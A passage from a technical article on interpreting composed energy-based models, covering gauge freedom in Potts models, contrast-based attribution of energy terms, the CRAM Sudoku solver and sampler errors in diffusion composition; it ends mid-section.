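Cocco, Feinauer and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Statistical Physics of Protein Sequences*, review these models and give the transformation that leaves the probabilities unchanged. For arbitrary numbers $K_{ij}(a)$ and $g_i$,

$$\begin{aligned}
J_{ij}(a,b)&\;\to\;J_{ij}(a,b)+K_{ij}(a)+K_{ji}(b)\\
h_i(a)&\;\to\;h_i(a)+g_i-\sum_{j\neq i}K_{ij}(a)
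\end{aligned}$$

Whatever a pair table gains in the first line, the single-variable tables lose in the second. (The formula printed in the review also subtracts $K_{ji}(a)$ from $h_i(a)$, which would change the probabilities.)

Modellers fix the gauge, meaning they add a convention that gives one definite set of numbers, usually in one of two ways. In the zero-sum convention, every single-variable table adds up to zero, and so does every row and column of every pair table. In the reference-state convention, the modeller picks one value of each variable as the reference, and every table entry that involves a reference value is zero.

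A two-cell example from the pencil puzzle Light Up, in which two bulbs may not shine on each other, shows how much the convention matters. Two facing cells each contain a bulb (1) or not (0). The pair table assigns an energy of 0 to the states (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) and 4 to (1,1), and there are no single-cell terms. The three permitted states each have a probability of 33.1%, and (1,1) has 0.6%. The pair term supplies all 4 units of energy in state (1,1).

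Converting this to the zero-sum convention means subtracting the row mean and column mean from each entry of the pair table, then adding back the mean of the whole table. The row and column for "bulb" each have mean 2, and the whole table has mean 1. The entry for (1,1) becomes $4-2-2+1=1$, and the full pair table becomes 1, −1, −1, 1. Each cell now gets its own term, worth 1 with a bulb and −1 without, and there is a constant of 1. In state (0,1), for example, the total is $-1+1-1+1=0$, as before.

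The original version was already in the reference-state convention, with "no bulb" as the reference. We could equally well choose "bulb". Here is the energy of state (1,1) in all three versions:

| Convention | Constant | First cell | Second cell | Pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference state: no bulb | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Zero-sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Reference state: bulb | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

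The pair term supplies everything, a quarter or nothing, depending on the version, and we couldn't distinguish the three versions by observing the model's outputs. The first row seems right only because we know from the puzzle's designer that the rule concerns pairs of bulbs. An auditor who gets a fitted model without a designer's rule doesn't have that reason to prefer the first row.

### How protein researchers choose a convention

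Protein researchers have faced this problem for years. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and related proteins from different species have similar chains. A Potts model of a family of these related proteins has one variable for each position in the chain, and each variable takes one of 21 values (the 20 amino acids or a gap). By Cocco and colleagues' formulas, a model with 100 positions has about 2.2 million parameters, of which about 203,000 are redundant.

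One use of these models is to predict which positions touch when the chain folds, since positions in contact tend to evolve together. This requires a single number for the strength of each pair table. Ekeberg, Lövkvist and colleagues (2013), in *Improved contact prediction in proteins*, start from the square root of the sum of the squared entries. That number depends on the gauge. For the pair of bulbs, it is 4 in either reference-state version and 2 in the zero-sum version. Ekeberg and colleagues first convert every table to the zero-sum convention because it makes the number as small as possible, so that a pair gets credit only for what single positions cannot account for.

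Their predictions could be checked against protein structures measured with X-rays. In one family, the 80 highest-scoring pairs were all in contact, as were 156 of the top 200. This is good evidence that the scores, which include a further statistical correction, are useful for finding contacts, but it doesn't show that the zero-sum division is the true one.

Ekeberg and colleagues also point out that the penalty on large parameters in their training procedure already selects one of the equivalent versions. The version selected depends on how strongly the penalty applies to single-position tables compared with pair tables. A modeller who has never thought about gauges may therefore have numbers that look unique, even though their division into terms depends on a training setting.

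Researchers who model where proteins bind to DNA do much the same with simpler tables. *Beyond position weight matrices* (2013) notes that adding the same constant to every entry for one position changes only the reference energy. It removes this freedom by minimising the sum of the squared entries, which makes the entries for each position sum to zero.

Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, show that the zero-sum and reference-state conventions belong to one family, whose members differ in the sequences they average over. The user chooses a probability distribution over sequences, which defines what they call a hierarchical gauge. The constant is then the average prediction, and a single-position term is the average effect of putting a given amino acid at that position. A pair term is what the pair adds beyond its two single-position effects.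 A uniform distribution gives the zero-sum convention, and putting all the probability on one natural sequence gives the reference-state convention.

They applied this to measurements of nearly all 160,000 variants of the protein GB1 at four positions. The model predicts how well each variant binds to an antibody, on a scale where one unit is a factor of two and higher is better. The natural protein has a predicted value of −0.21, compared with an average of −4.68. In the zero-sum convention, single-position terms supply 2.32 of this 4.47 difference and pair terms supply 2.15. With the natural protein as the reference, the constant is −0.21 and every other term for that protein is zero. Both descriptions are correct, but the zero-sum version is suited to explaining how the natural protein differs from a random variant, and the reference-state version to predicting the effects of mutating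 it.

Other choices of distribution revealed local patterns. Posfai and colleagues averaged over one group of well-binding variants, defined by the amino acids at positions 41 and 54. Mutating position 41 away from this group lowered binding by 3.39 on average, and mutating position 54 lowered it by 3.75, but when both were mutated, the pair terms added back 2.85. This is probably because one harmful mutation nearly destroys the protein's function, so a second can do little further damage.

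A companion paper, Posfai, McCandlish and Kinney (2025), *Symmetry, gauge freedoms, and the interpretability of sequence-function relationships*, connects the problem to symmetry. Relabelling the letters at one position leaves the form of these models unchanged. Giving every letter its own parameter respects that symmetry but creates one parameter too many. The reference-state convention removes the extra parameter by dropping the one for a chosen letter, but it then treats that letter differently from the others.

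Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney (2026) advise fixing the gauge before interpreting any parameter or comparing the parameters of two models. The software they describe in *Gaugefixer* can do this in seconds for a model with millions of parameters, so computing power is no longer a reason to skip this step.

Fixing the gauge doesn't make everything comparable, as Angioletti, Nobile and colleagues (2026) explain in *PHASE*. They modelled the shapes that a single protein, the adenosine A2A receptor, takes in computer simulations. They fitted one Potts model to simulations of the inactive receptor and another to simulations of the active receptor, and put both in the zero-sum convention. Each shape's score is its energy in the inactive model minus its energy in the active model. Its probabilities under the two models are related by

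$$\log\frac{p_{\text{active}}(x)}{p_{\text{inactive}}(x)}=\text{score}(x)+\log\frac{Z_{\text{inactive}}}{Z_{\text{active}}}$$

They did not compute the normalisers, so the score includes an unknown offset, the same one that affects the "or" formula. The score can still rank shapes from more inactive to more active, but a score of zero does not mean that a shape is equally probable under both models.

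Angioletti and colleagues also calculated scores for separate regions of the receptor. Two sets of simulations without any drug had similar scores on the outside of the cell membrane but differed more on the inside, where one of the two receptors was attached to a signalling protein. This finding is sensible, but a regional score is less well founded than the overall one. A region's energy contains the single terms of its own residues (the links of the chain) and every pair term with at least one residue in the region. If a pair term crosses the region's border, moving some of its energy to the single term of the residue outside changes the region's energy but not the model. Such a change of gauge can therefore alter the ranking of shapes by regional score, though never the ranking by overall score.

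### Purifying interactions

Statisticians have their own remedy for the same problem in generalised additive models. These models predict an outcome, such as a patient's risk, from a sum of functions of single variables, often with functions of pairs added. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that effects can move freely between the single and pair functions, so the same model supports contradictory interpretations.

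Their first example is the logical AND of two yes-or-no variables, which is the bulb table divided by 4. They rewrite both AND and OR as a constant, two single-variable effects, and a pair effect that depends only on whether the variables are equal. The pair effects have the same size and differ only in sign. Calling one model "an AND interaction" and the other "an OR interaction" therefore describes the single-variable effects as much as the interaction. The problem also arises with continuous variables. For instance, $X_1+X_2+X_1X_2$ looks like two separate effects plus an interaction, but it equals $(X_1+1)(X_2+1)-1$, which looks like only an interaction.

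Lengerich and colleagues define a pure interaction as the variation in the outcome that no smaller set of variables can explain. They compute it by moving averages out of the larger tables:

1. Take a row of a pair table, subtract its mean from every entry, and add that mean to the matching entry of the single-variable table.
2. Do the same for the other rows and for the columns, and repeat until every row and column has mean zero.
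3. Move the mean of each single-variable table into the constant.

The procedure never changes the predictions. If all combinations of values have equal weight, one pass is enough and gives the zero-sum convention. With unequal weights, the procedure needs several passes but still reaches a unique answer.

The weights come from a reference distribution, which says how common each combination of values is. The bulb example shows their effect. Suppose that each cell has a bulb with probability $p$, independently of the other. The 4 units of energy in state (1,1) then divide into

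$$\underbrace{4p^2}_{\text{constant}}+\underbrace{4p(1-p)}_{\text{first cell}}+\underbrace{4p(1-p)}_{\text{second cell}}+\underbrace{4(1-p)^2}_{\text{pair}}$$

If bulbs are rare, with $p=0.1$, the pair term supplies 3.24 of the 4 units. At $p=0.5$ it supplies 1, as in the zero-sum convention, and at $p=0.9$ it supplies only 0.04. As $p$ approaches 0 or 1, the split approaches one of the two reference-state versions.

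For a model fitted to data, Lengerich and colleagues consider the true data distribution to be the correct reference, and they estimate it from the training set. The choice is less clear for a model that generates images. Weighting all possible images equally would compare a face mostly with random static. The training images or the combined model's own outputs would be a better reference, but the two can differ a lot if the model combines concepts that rarely occur together in the training data. Anyone who reports a pure effect of "smiling" should say which reference they used.

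### What every convention preserves

All of these conventions agree on the probability of each output and on the difference in total energy between any two outputs. They also agree on anything calculated from those differences. In the bulb example,

$$E(1,1)-E(1,0)-E(0,1)+E(0,0)=4$$

in all three versions, because it uses only totals. This figure measures how much worse two bulbs are together than their separate effects would predict. It is a sound basis for saying that the model penalises the combination, even though the energy of the pair term in state (1,1) can be 4, 1 or 0.

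An auditor who wants to make a statement about one term needs something external to fix that term, such as its own training data, human labels or a written rule. The term's weighted energy difference between two outputs then doesn't depend on offsets or the choice of gauge. If nothing external fixes the term, the statement holds only relative to a convention, which the auditor should name. Credit-sharing methods such as Shapley values need a similar choice of baseline.

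Whether a term counts as a single effect or an interaction depends on the choice of variables. *Modeling Discrete Data with High-Order Vector Potts Models* (De Clercq, Moody and de Mulatier, 2026) studies changes of variables that preserve the normaliser but turn pair terms into terms with three or more variables. Suppose that $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are switches with the values +1 and −1, and that the energy contains the pair term $s_2s_3$. We could also describe the same switches with $t_1=s_1$, $t_2=s_1s_2$ and $t_3=s_3$. The pair term then becomes $t_1t_2t_3$, an interaction of all three variables. In a puzzle, the cells are the obvious variables, but there may be no obvious choice for a model that learns its own codes, as COMET does.

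## Reading each term's energy at an output

Once training data, labels or a written rule have fixed each term, one kind of per-term statement is exact. Take two outputs, $x$ and $x'$. Dividing their probabilities cancels the normaliser, and taking the logarithm leaves a sum:

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{p(x')}=-\sum_k w_k\big[E_k(x)-E_k(x')\big]=\sum_k c_k,\qquad c_k=w_k\big[E_k(x')-E_k(x)\big]$$

The number $c_k$ is term $k$'s contribution to the comparison. A positive contribution makes $x$ more probable relative to $x'$, and each unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The contributions add up to the total with nothing left over. (A model that runs at a temperature other than one needs every contribution divided by that temperature.)

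The formula requires energies, but ordinary diffusion models output only slopes. In principle, one can recover the difference $E_k(x')-E_k(x)$ by adding up the slope along a path from $x$ to $x'$. If the network outputs an energy, every path gives the same answer. Wang and colleagues checked this property for a combination of energies trained on clusters in a plane. They measured the curl of the combined slope, which is zero for the gradient of an energy, and found only numerical noise. If a network outputs the slope directly, different paths between the same two images can give different contributions for the same term.

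### A large energy is not a large contribution

Reading the energies at the output alone, without $x'$, can mislead about which term had more influence. In the two-term example, the output $x=3$ has energy 4.5 under A and 1.5 under B. Both terms have a lowest energy of zero, so each value is the increase in energy from that term's best point to $x=3$. The output is three units from A's best point and only one from B's, so A has the larger energy but less influence on the output.

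This is not an accident of the numbers. If two quadratic terms have stiffnesses $a$ and $b$ and their centres are a distance $d$ apart, their energies at the lowest point of the sum are

$$E_A=\frac a2\left(\frac{bd}{a+b}\right)^2,\qquad E_B=\frac b2\left(\frac{ad}{a+b}\right)^2,\qquad \frac{E_A}{E_B}=\frac ba.$$

B is three times as stiff as A, so it ends up with a third of A's energy.

Giving the most credit to the term with the lowest energy doesn't work either. A term that assigns zero energy to every output would always get the most credit, even though it has no influence.

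For image models, a low energy does not show that an image resembles the term's training data. Wang and colleagues tested an energy network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of animals and vehicles, by comparing unseen CIFAR-10 photos with photos of house numbers. The house number had the higher energy in only about 30% of pairs, so the network usually gave lower energy to the kind of image it had not been trained on. The steepness of the energy distinguished the two kinds much better, and was greater for the house number in about 88% of pairs.

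### Slopes cancel

Steepness doesn't help with credit, though. At any minimum in the interior of the space of outputs, the weighted gradients of the terms add up to zero:

$$\sum_k w_k\nabla E_k(x)=0$$

With two terms, the gradients are therefore equal and opposite at every pixel, so a rule that assigns credit by gradient size will always split it 50–50. At $x=3$ the slopes are +3 and −3. If B were 300 times as stiff as A, instead of three times, the minimum would move to 3.987 and B would determine the output almost completely, but the slopes would still be equal and opposite, at +3.987 and −3.987.

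With more terms, the gradients can differ in size, but at a minimum each is still minus the sum of the others. This rule can fail when pixel values have limits, because the total slope may not be zero at a minimum on a limit. It also usually fails at a random draw from the model, which is rarely at a minimum. At a draw of 3.5, for example, the slopes are 3.5 and −1.5, which sum to 2. A sum of this size is typical for this model and comes from the sampler's random noise.

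Each term's gradient shows which way that term would move the output next. If two terms have large opposing gradients around a generated face's mouth, they conflict there, which is useful to know when the mouth looks wrong. But opposing gradients show only where terms conflict, and a term can strongly shape a region that no other term opposes.

### The alternative decides the credit

Here are the exact contributions to the output 3 when we compare it with four alternatives:

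| Alternative | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Total | Odds in favour of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.5 | +22.5 | +18 | 66 million to 1 |
| 4 | +3.5 | −1.5 | +2 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 6 | +13.5 | +4.5 | +18 | 66 million to 1 |
| 3.1 | +0.305 | −0.285 | +0.02 | 1.02 to 1 |

The output is 3 rather than 0 because of B, although A favors 0. When the alternative is 4, the roles are reversed. The alternatives 0 and 6 are equally improbable, but both terms favor 3 over 6, and A supplies three quarters of the energy difference. When the alternative is 3.1, each term's contribution is about 15 times as large as their sum, because the terms' slopes cancel at 3.

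No row of this table is more correct than the others, so the choice of alternative depends on the question being asked. Someone who wants to know why a generated face is smiling should compare it with the same face not smiling. In the earlier example of a "smiling" term that also responds to hair, the term has energy 1 for a smiling face with black hair, 3 for an unsmiling face with black hair and 4 for an unsmiling blond face. The term's contribution is 2 when the smiling face is compared with the unsmiling face with black hair, but 3 when it is compared with the unsmiling blond face, because the difference in hair color adds 1.

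If there is no obvious alternative to compare with, one option is to average the contributions over the combined model's own outputs. For $x=3$ this gives 0.125 for A and 0.375 for B, a ratio of one to three, which matches the ratio of their stiffnesses. This is a sensible answer only to the question "why 3 rather than what this model usually produces?" It would change with the distribution used for the average, as pure effects did in the previous section.

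The ring of compromise points in Wang and colleagues' conjunction shows the same reversal in two dimensions. They don't report the energies of individual samples, but the geometry allows an estimate if every cluster is assumed to have a standard deviation of 0.5, which roughly fits the spread of their samples for the negation. Halfway between the corner cluster at (3, 3) and the axis cluster at (4, 0), each term's energy is about 5 above its minimum, so the readings are tied. Compared with (3, 3), the axis term contributes +14.3 and the corner term −5. Compared with (4, 0), the two contributions are swapped. There is no good way to credit such a sample to one term, but each term's contribution can be calculated exactly once a comparison point such as (3, 3) is chosen.

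### Satisfied rules read zero

Constraint puzzles are an extreme case of the problem with raw readings. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) describes how John Hopfield and David Tank turned such puzzles into energies in the 1980s. The energy is the quantity to minimise plus a weighted penalty for each broken constraint. For the shortest round trip through a set of cities, one term measures distance, and the others penalise two cities in one position of the tour, one city in two positions, and the wrong total number of entries.

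In a valid tour all the penalties are zero, so the distance term supplies the whole energy. Reading the terms at the output would therefore give distance all the credit, even though the distance term alone is lowest for a "tour" that visits no cities. The contrast formula correctly shows that only the penalties favour the valid tour over the empty one, and that distance counts against it. When the valid tour is compared with a longer valid tour, the whole difference in energy comes from distance.

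Dehghani also warns that invalid answers get the lowest energy if the penalties are too weak, and that the energy landscape becomes hard to search if they are too strong. The contrast formula gives the threshold that the penalties must exceed. If leaving out a city shortens the trip by 10 units, the penalties for leaving it out must add up to more than 10.

A Sudoku has no distance term. Every rule has zero energy at the correct solution, so these energies can't be used to explain why that solution is correct or why any particular cell has its digit.

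The terms' energies can locate errors. Suppose someone changes one cell of a solved Sudoku from 5 to 7. Its row, column and box each already contain a 7, so the change creates two or three clashing pairs of cells, depending on whether the box's 7 is also in the changed cell's row or column. The changed cell is the only one in every clashing pair, which identifies it as the error. Locating errors is harder when several digits are wrong, because a clashing pair shows only that at least one of its two cells is wrong.

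### CRAM

Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, show that a model can learn these penalties from solved puzzles. Their model, CRAM (short for Compact Reasoning Associative Memory), is a Potts model like the ones protein researchers use. It has a table of costs $K_{ij}$ for each pair of cells and a list of costs $B_i$ for each single cell. During a search a cell may hold a belief $\mathbf p_i$, meaning a probability for each digit, and the energy is

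$$E(\mathbf p)=\frac1\beta\sum_i\mathbf p_i^{\top}\log\mathbf p_i+\frac12\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbf p_i^{\top}K_{ij}\,\mathbf p_j+\sum_iB_i^{\top}\mathbf p_i,$$

where $\beta$ is the inverse of the temperature. The first sum vanishes once every cell has a definite digit. What remains is one cost for each pair of cells and one for each cell, which is a sum of terms that anyone can look up. A Sudoku has 3,240 pairs of cells, and CRAM starts with all of its 263,169 costs at zero. It receives no information about which cells share a row, column or box.

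Its training method, called pseudolikelihood, is an application of the contrast formula. For each blank cell $i$ in a solved training puzzle, it keeps the rest of the solution fixed and compares the boards that result from putting each digit $a$ in that cell:

$$q_i(a)=\frac{e^{-E(x\text{ with }a\text{ in cell }i)}}{\sum_b e^{-E(x\text{ with }b\text{ in cell }i)}}$$

The full normaliser and every term that doesn't involve cell $i$ cancel. Training adjusts the energies of the remaining terms to make the correct digit more probable. A penalty on the size of the energies sets the unnecessary ones to exactly zero.

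Training on 1,000 puzzles took 42 milliseconds on one graphics processor. To solve a new puzzle, CRAM starts four searches from random digits and changes one cell at a time, mostly cells with unusually high energy. It stops when a board's energy is no higher than that of the training solutions, within a tolerance of 0.001. Across three training runs and 412,786 test puzzles, it solved 99.996%. The 51 failed searches ran out of time, and CRAM never stopped at a wrong board.

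The learned costs are as readable as one could hope for. In every run, Hoover and colleagues found positive costs for equal digits on exactly the 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box, and no cost on any other pair. Since the model had no information about the layout, this is strong evidence that the terms are the rules of Sudoku. (It has about 7,700 nonzero costs, some 400 more than nine for each of those pairs. The others are probably small single-cell costs, because the training solutions have energies very slightly below zero.)

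A satisfied rule has zero energy partly by convention, because of gauge freedom. If a clash has energy $h$, the zero-sum version of the same model gives a satisfied pair an energy of $-h/9$ and a clashing pair $8h/9$. The difference between clashing and not clashing is $h$ in both versions. The penalty on the size of the energies selects the version with the zeros.

Sudoku is also an easy case, as Hoover and colleagues point out, because its rules are about pairs of cells. They solved every test puzzle with penalties set by hand, using the same number for every clash. Plain CRAM solved no mazes with several routes, where the answer depends on each cell's distance from the goal. An extension with a hidden layer solved 999 of 1,000, but some of its pair penalties depend on what that layer computes for each maze, so there is no single fixed table to read.

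Their experiment with simpler mazes, which have a single route, shows that the terms' energies may not explain an answer even when it is right. CRAM solved all 1,000 test mazes with 18 learned costs. Yet on every maze in their development set, an empty board with no route marked had a lower energy than the solution, so by the contrast formula the terms together favour the empty board. CRAM finds the route because its search starts with every open cell marked and removes dead ends one at a time, a process that a list of the terms' energies would not show.

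A zero reading also only shows that the board satisfies the rules the model learned. When Hoover and colleagues trained CRAM on very few puzzles, it settled on many incorrect solutions.

Other energy-based solvers have no separate rules to inspect. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns one energy over a network's internal states and solves 99.9% of puzzles from the same Sudoku collection. The slope of the energy guides the model's search and signals when to stop. Hoover and colleagues found that when this rule stopped the search on a Sudoku, the board was wrong 0.21% of the time. An energy is flat wherever its slopes cancel, which can happen at a wrong board. The rule didn't work at all on the single-route mazes, because the slope remained steep even at correct answers.

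### Tracing one cell to the rules that force it

Hoover and colleagues read the rules from CRAM's costs, but they don't trace any cell's value to particular rules. Tracing a value requires more than the energies at the solution, as a small Sudoku shows. Each of the digits 1 to 4 must appear once in every row, column and two-by-two box. The five clues are in bold.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
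|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 4 | 3 | **1** | **2** |
| **Row 2** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **Row 3** | **3** | **1** | 2 | 4 |
| **Row 4** | **2** | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Fifty-six pairs of cells must not hold equal digits. Each pair gives one rule, whose energy is 1 if the two digits are equal and 0 otherwise. All 56 rules have energy 0 here.

We can explain the 3 in row 2, column 4 exactly by comparing the board with a copy that has a 4 in that cell. The new 4 would clash with the 4 to its left and the 4 below it, so the two rules against those clashes contribute 1 each and the other 54 rules contribute nothing. But this explanation assumes the rest of the solution. Both of the existing 4s are part of the answer too, and someone who asks why the cell contains a 3 may reasonably ask why they are there.

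To trace the value back to the clues, we need a set of rules that forces it. A set of rules $R$ forces the value $a$ in cell $i$ if every board that keeps the clues and has some other value in that cell breaks a rule in $R$. In terms of energies, this means

$$\min_{x:\;x_i\neq a,\;\text{clues kept}}\;\sum_{r\in R}E_r(x)>0.$$

A forcing set is minimal if it stops forcing the value as soon as we drop any one of its rules. For the 3, six rules are enough:

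- Three of them concern the cell below. It can't equal the 3 or the 1 in its row, or the 2 at the top of its column, so it must be 4.
- The other three concern the cell itself. It can't equal the 1 in its box, the 2 above it or the 4 below it, so it must be 3.

Removing any one of the six rules allows another digit. The set contains only one of the two rules from the contrast, leaving out the clash with the 4 on the left, and it includes three rules that don't involve the cell. Nothing in the energies distinguishes these six rules from the other 50.

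Minimal sets are often not unique. The 4 in the top left corner follows from three rules that exclude 1, 2 and 3. The corner shares its row with one clue of 2 and its column with another, and the rule for either clue can exclude 2, which gives two minimal sets of three rules. Some longer minimal sets omit the rule that separates the corner from the 1 in its row, because a 1 in the corner would still eventually leave a cell in the bottom row with no possible digit. Saying that a rule was responsible for the 4 is therefore too strong unless the rule belongs to every minimal set, in which case the 4 depends on it.

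A single pass through the rules is enough to find one minimal set. The pass starts with all the rules and tests them one at a time, dropping each one if the remaining rules still force the value. A rule that is needed when tested is still needed after more rules are dropped, so no rule has to be tested twice. The order of testing determines which minimal set the pass finds. A full-size Sudoku needs 810 tests per cell.

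Each test has to prove that no board with another value in the cell obeys the remaining rules. A search like CRAM's can't prove this, because it may have run out of time before finding such a board. An exact solver can, and Hoover and colleagues mention earlier methods that learn pair costs much as CRAM does and then pass them to an exact solver. The resulting explanation describes the puzzle and its rules, not the steps CRAM took. CRAM changes cells at random until nothing clashes, so it may have placed the 3 long before the 4 below it.

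### What Logical Intelligence says about Kona

The difference between a score and a trace matters commercially. In January 2026 Logical Intelligence, which develops energy-based reasoning systems, announced Kona 1.0, a model aimed at sectors such as energy and manufacturing, where customers must be able to audit a system before deploying it. The product page, *Kona 1.0*, promises that the model "replaces trust with proof" and makes audits possible.

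Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) comes closest to giving a reason. The post says the energy can score partial answers, which lets the system work out which constraint an answer violates and which step introduced the contradiction. But it also describes Kona's energy as a single global score over a draft made of continuous vectors, and one score can't identify a broken rule by itself. An energy of 7, for example, could come from seven small faults or one large one. The slope of the score could show which part of the draft to change, but not which rule was broken. To name the rule, Kona would need separate terms, as CRAM has, or a separate program that checks the rules, which is easy to write for Sudoku. The post doesn't explain which of these Kona uses, if either.

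The published test results concern accuracy. Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) reports that Kona solved 96.2% of the hard puzzles in a public demonstration, in about a third of a second each. CRAM's 99.996% is for a different set of puzzles, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The post repeats the claim that Kona "can identify which constraints are broken", again without describing a method or testing how often it identifies them correctly. An auditor would first want to know whether Kona returned wrong grids for the remaining 3.8% or detected that it had failed, but the post doesn't report this.

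Later publicity stresses repeatability. TWiT's *Why Energy-Based AI Models Could Change How Businesses Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an AI-generated and human-reviewed summary of an interview with the company's chief strategy officer, describes such models as deterministic and lists transparency among their benefits. Determinism lets an auditor reproduce a decision, but it doesn't supply the reasons for it, since even a model with one opaque energy can be deterministic.

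The company has good evidence of checkable reasoning for another product, Aleph, its agent for writing code and proofs. Logical Intelligence (2026) reports that Aleph solved 668 of 672 problems in a benchmark of formal mathematics. A program can check such proofs line by line, without trusting the system that wrote them. The proofs don't depend on reading an energy, so they are not evidence that Kona's energy can be broken down by rule. Comparable evidence for Kona would be a worked decision with its named constraints, the contribution of each one against a rejected alternative, and a set of constraints that an independent solver confirms is enough to force the choice.

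## Ruling out the sampler as the cause

The contributions in the previous section compare two outputs exactly, but they explain why the model returned one of them only if the sampler followed the energies, which samplers often fail to do. In diffusion models, the usual way of combining terms draws from a slightly different distribution than the one the summed energy defines. In puzzle solvers, the search can stop at a local minimum instead of the lowest-energy solution. An auditor who overlooks either problem will credit the terms with an effect of the sampler or search.

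### Adding scores at every noise level

A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, using the score for the current noise level at each step. The usual way to combine two models is to add their scores at every level. In *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, Du and colleagues explain why this goes wrong. Denoising retraces the noising process backwards, so it needs the score of the product after noise has spread it out:

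$$\tilde q_t(x)\;\propto\;\int q^1(x_0)\,q^2(x_0)\,q(x\mid x_0)\,dx_0$$

Here $q(x\mid x_0)$ is the probability that noise turns the clean image $x_0$ into $x$. Adding the scores gives the product of two distributions that each received noise separately:

$$q_t(x)\;\propto\;\int q^1(x_0)\,q(x\mid x_0)\,dx_0\;\cdot\int q^2(x_0)\,q(x\mid x_0)\,dx_0$$

The two expressions agree without noise, but at intermediate noise levels they generally differ.

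The two-term example shows by how much. Term A is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and term B has mean 4 and variance 1/3. Add noise of variance 1:

| Distribution | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| A with noise | 0 | 2 |
| B with noise | 4 | 1.33 |
| What the summed scores describe | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| The product with noise | 3 | 1.25 |

A term's pull on the mean is inversely proportional to its variance. The noise reduces the pulls of A and B from 1 and 3 to 0.5 and 0.75, so B's share drops from 0.75 to 0.6. As the noise increases, B's share approaches one half, however small its original variance was.

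The size of a term's score at a given step therefore doesn't measure its contribution to the final energy. At $x=3$ and this noise level, the score of A is −1.5 and that of B is +0.75, so A's is twice as large, although without noise the two scores are equal in size at that point. Adding up the score sizes over a whole run would give a total that depends heavily on how many steps the sampler spent at each noise level.

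The error also reaches the final output. For these two terms, we can work out exactly what happens when a sampler starts at very high noise and lowers it in tiny steps:

| Sampler | Mean output | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact draws from the product | 3 | 0.5 |
| Summed scores, fresh noise at each step | 2.70 | 0.42 |
| Summed scores, no fresh noise | 2.54 | 0 |

The terms are the same in all three rows. An auditor who saw only outputs near 2.54 might conclude that B was less than twice as stiff as A, when it is three times as stiff.

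The sampler's error has no upper limit. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) derives the noiseless sampler's output for Gaussians combined with weights that sum to one. The output's variance is the weighted geometric mean of the terms' variances, but it should be the weighted harmonic mean. For two equally weighted terms with variances 0.01 and 100, the sampler gives a variance of 1 instead of 0.02, which is 50 times too large.

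Summed scores are correct at every noise level, however, if each term controls its own part of the image and leaves the rest as it is in a shared background model. The theory of projective composition formalizes this condition.

### Markov chain steps at each noise level

Du and colleagues keep the summed scores but change how the sampler uses them. The distributions that the summed scores describe still form a usable path, because they start near pure noise and end at the true product. They just aren't linked to each other by the noising process, so a single denoising step doesn't carry a sample correctly from one to the next. The remedy is to let the sample settle at each level:

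1. Draw a starting image of pure noise.
2. At the current noise level, take several steps of a Markov chain, such as Langevin sampling, that follow the summed scores.
3. Move to the next lower noise level, start from the current image and repeat.

In the example, the sampler would settle around 2.4 at a noise variance of 1. This is harmless because the target moves to 3 as the noise disappears.

The simplest version needs almost no new code. It repeats the ordinary denoising step at one noise level, with the added noise scaled up by $\sqrt2$. Without this scaling the chain runs at half the intended temperature, so every energy difference counts double. (The paper gives the temperature as $1/\sqrt2$, but that is the factor for the noise's standard deviation, and temperature goes with its square.)

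If the networks output energies, the sampler can also check each proposed move and reject some of those that raise the energy. This Metropolis correction removes the error caused by finite step sizes. Du and colleagues combine it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the sample momentum so that it travels further between checks.

One experiment compared samplers on the product of a ring of eight clusters and a thin vertical strip. With energy networks, ordinary denoising produced points whose average log-probability under the true product was −6.03, compared with 2.72 for corrected Hamiltonian sampling. The points from ordinary denoising therefore had 8.75 units more energy on average, though the terms were identical. More computation alone didn't close the gap. A score model trained with enough extra noise levels to use as much computation as the Markov chains reached only −2.92, while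 the chains reached between 1.79 and 2.40 with a standard score model.

One test involved generating images of coloured blocks with cubes at up to five given positions. The table shows how often energy networks put every cube in the right place.

| Sampler | 1 cube | 3 cubes | 5 cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary denoising | 71.0% | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Langevin steps | 81.3% | 66.6% | 54.8% |
| Hamiltonian steps with correction | 91.6% | 80.1% | 72.7% |

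These gains can't all come from fixing the summed scores. With one cube, the combined formula reduces to a single model, so its score is correct, yet the best sampler still gained 20.6 points, close to its 21.7-point gain with five cubes. The better samplers evidently correct other errors too, such as those from the step size. For an auditor, either kind of error means that the sampler may have caused a misplaced cube.

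The effect was largest when Du and colleagues added a classifier's score to an image model's to generate images of a chosen class of object. The classifier recognised the requested class in 18.6% of images made with ordinary denoising and 94.6% of those made with corrected Hamiltonian sampling. From the ordinary denoising results alone, the class term would seem to have little influence.

Sampling takes up to five times as long with these methods, and energy networks double the memory and computation. The method also failed on a product of two distributions that don't overlap.

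### Weighting and resampling

A Markov chain improves one sample at a time, while sequential Monte Carlo runs many samples, called particles, in parallel and copies the ones that fit the target best. *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (Thornton, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses sequential Monte Carlo to combine diffusion models.

They first need an energy for each model. Training a network to output one from scratch is unstable, so they take a finished diffusion model with score $s$ and train an energy network to have the matching slope, by minimising

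$$\mathbb E\,\big\|\nabla E_\theta(x,t)+s(x,t)\big\|^2.$$

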